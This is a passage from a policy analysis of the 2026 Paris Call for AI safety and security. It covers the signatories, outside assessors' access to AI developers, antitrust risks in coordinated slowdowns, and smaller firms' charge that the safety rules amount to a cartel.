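On 9 November 2026, France hosted a meeting of about 50 political leaders, company executives and researchers that produced the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). Accounts of who signed it differ. The Dutch government's copy, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries and nine companies, while *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports six countries and ten companies.

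The extra countries on the Dutch list are Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. All three had leaders at the meeting, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026), so one list may include countries that attended but did not sign, or the two lists may have been compiled at different times. The extra company in Stanciuc's count is the Japanese developer Sakana AI. Both lists include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, the French developer Mistral and the Canadian developer Cohere.

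The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The call remains open to new signatories, and BetaKit notes that it isn't clear how anyone will enforce it.

Developers that signed the call promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to support independent evaluation "where appropriate", and to build ways to shut down their models, including during training and internal use. Governments and companies also agreed to work on a common evaluation framework with shared technical standards, and to share information about serious incidents. The signatories did not agree on a shared limit for risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacked teeth.

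Several of these promises could still help developers agree on a level later. The signatories will publish the "non-sensitive" results of their evaluations in a standard format and collect them in a public repository. Comparable results would give each developer some of the evidence its rivals hold. In the earlier example, each developer's reading of the danger was secret, so its rivals had to guess it.

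However, the word "non-sensitive" leaves a gap. Developers normally have a reason to publish a moderately bad result, because observers will assume something worse if it is missing. But if a developer withheld a result about biological weapons because publishing it would help terrorists, observers couldn't tell whether the result was good or bad. The signatories could narrow this gap by publishing a list of every test they ran and letting an independent body confirm whether each withheld result was above or below an agreed threshold.

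Alaga and Schuett's scheme for coordinated pausing requires more than the shutdown mechanisms that signatories have promised to build. Those mechanisms would make a pause technically possible, and other developers could learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong. But the signatories haven't agreed on what would trigger a pause or who would decide to end it. A trigger would be well suited to a vote, because every signatory would already be able to comply.

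Developers also promised to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities establish or recognise. The effect of this promise varies by country. The United States has no mandatory federal safety standard for frontier models, so the promise currently has little effect on OpenAI and Anthropic there.

### Overlapping memberships

Only Anthropic and OpenAI belong to all three of these groups.

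| Company | Planning the Standards Authority | Signed the White House Accord | Signed the Paris call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI | yes | yes | yes |
| Google | yes | yes | no |
| Meta, Nvidia, SpaceXAI | no | yes | no |
| Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere | no | no | yes |

None of these groups includes a Chinese developer. A company that disliked a strict rule in one group could leave and cite its membership in another, as Lerner and Tirole's work on choosing between standards bodies would predict. So far companies have little reason to do this, because none of the groups requires very much of its members.

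Britain has added a fourth initiative. On 4 December 2026 King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles for AI to executives from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle is that developers and deployers should share "a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The principles aren't designed to shape future regulation, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), but the British government also wants to use its presidency of the G20 to bring together countries willing to regulate AI. Unlike the companies, a group of governments with large markets could penalise a developer that refuses to join.

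### How much outside assessors can see

A common level would bind developers only if outsiders could check it. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, and Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would do the same. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) reproduces Altman's post. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, made this promise without a contract or penalty requiring it.

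The resulting programme was narrower than promised. In November OpenAI announced that staff from four safety and research organisations would become "embedded assessors". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticised the arrangement, saying that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, said that if an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts its assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

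OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Its assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and the company has a process for responding to what they learn informally. Its point about standards is reasonable, since "employee-like access" could mean many things and neither company had defined it in September.

The restrictions matter because penalties have to be larger when breaches are harder to find. If assessors caught a fifth of breaches instead of half, the penalty would have to be two and a half times as large to have the same deterrent effect. Employees are also less likely to start a conversation if they know the company will hear about it.

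Developers could standardise the access they give assessors, for example by agreeing on a minimum number of staff interviews that the company doesn't attend, or on a list of records that every assessor may read. Both are easy to count, unlike the danger posed by a model. A developer that behaves well and wants to prove it also gains from strict access rules for everyone, because they make its rivals' promises more believable too.

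### What competition law allows

Amodei wrote in his September essay that competition law might prevent rivals from discussing how fast to develop AI. He suggested that the US government could mediate these discussions, or at least "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman sees no need to wait for a waiver.

Six days after the essay, lawyers for four subscribers to the companies' AI products sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all the companies' paying subscribers in the United States. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports their claim that the companies agreed to slow down on 12 September, when Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals, and that slower progress makes the subscriptions less valuable.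 The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers described the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026).

The plaintiffs object to agreements among rivals, but not to companies that slow down on their own or ask the government for regulation or an exemption. American law usually draws the same distinction. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it doesn't require a company to develop products as fast as it can, and courts generally protect companies that lobby together for a law.

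An agreement may be hard to prove, because the executives endorsed a general idea in public and nobody named a speed or a penalty. But the lawsuit points to a legal risk in conditional commitments. If one developer publicly offers to slow down when its rivals do, and they publicly accept, a court could treat the exchange as an agreement even without a signature. Separate contracts with one auditor, which Alaga and Schuett suggest, might not avoid this risk, because courts have sometimes treated parallel contracts with a common partner as one agreement among rivals.

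Courts might reject a safety defence from AI developers who agreed to slow down, even if the developers could show that racing raised the risk of catastrophe. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from a professional society that banned its engineers from competing on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that an agreement must be judged by its effect on competition, and that rivals can't defend it by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

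Competition law is less strict about agreements on product standards. Courts usually weigh their benefits to customers against any harm to competition. A 2004 US law also protects standards bodies from the usual triple damages if they notify the government and their procedures are open, balanced and based on consensus. It does not protect the companies that take part. A closed group of three companies might not qualify, and neither might a body that decides by a plain median vote, since American standards bodies generally understand consensus as more than a simple majority.

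Companies can also pack a vote on safety standards, as makers of steel pipes did in 1980. The National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments write into law, was due to vote on approving plastic pipes for electrical wiring. The steel pipe makers recruited 230 new members to attend the meeting, and the proposal failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that lobbying protections did not shield the steel pipe makers from competition law. A developer that filled an AI standards body with allies could face a similar lawsuit, so competition law offers some protection against packed votes.

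The two executives' positions may therefore be compatible. OpenAI doesn't need an exemption to admit assessors, publish test results or promise to delay its own models. Rivals who want to agree on a common number of months between releases probably need one, because such a limit directly reduces what they offer customers. A common minimum of testing hours falls between these cases. Sealed proposals would keep rivals from learning one another's costs and plans, which is a separate worry in competition law, but the resulting level would still be an agreement. The developers would be much safer legally if a government set the level itself or supervised the vote closely.

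### Who writes the rules

The day after Amodei's essay, Aiden Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but disputes who would write the rules, which companies could take part and "whose interests the rules are protecting".

Gomez's charge differs from the one in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs say that the leaders will slow themselves down, which would help a smaller company such as Cohere to catch up. Outsiders often gain when a cartel restricts its own members. Gomez's concern makes more sense for rules that also bind smaller companies, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of their revenue. A testing programme that costs $40 million a year would take 0.1% of the revenue of a developer that earns $40 billion, and 10% of the revenue of one that earns $400 million. Salop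 and Scheffman call this raising rivals' costs, and it could happen even if the leaders sincerely believed that the tests were necessary.

The founders of the Standards Authority have some evidence against the charge. They first sought federal oversight, which would have limited their own control, and their plan would apply first to the most capable models, which are mostly their own. Smaller developers would face no tests until their models crossed the threshold.

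But smaller developers that are exempt from the first tests also have little say in them. By the time their models qualify for testing, the leading developers will have written the tests and spread the cost of preparing over several years. Some people in the industry fear that the Authority would become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-source models. A person who has worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the existing industry body, doubts that a new organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes create one mainly to answer public concern.

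The founders could address much of Gomez's objection without weakening the tests. They could give smaller developers a vote before the rules apply to them, although that could also lower the median. They could charge fees in proportion to revenue, or pay for shared test tools that every developer can use for free. The leaders would lose little by making these concessions if safety were their main aim, so outsiders could learn something about their motives from a refusal. Gomez's company signed the Paris call two months after his post, when the text was already open to any developer.
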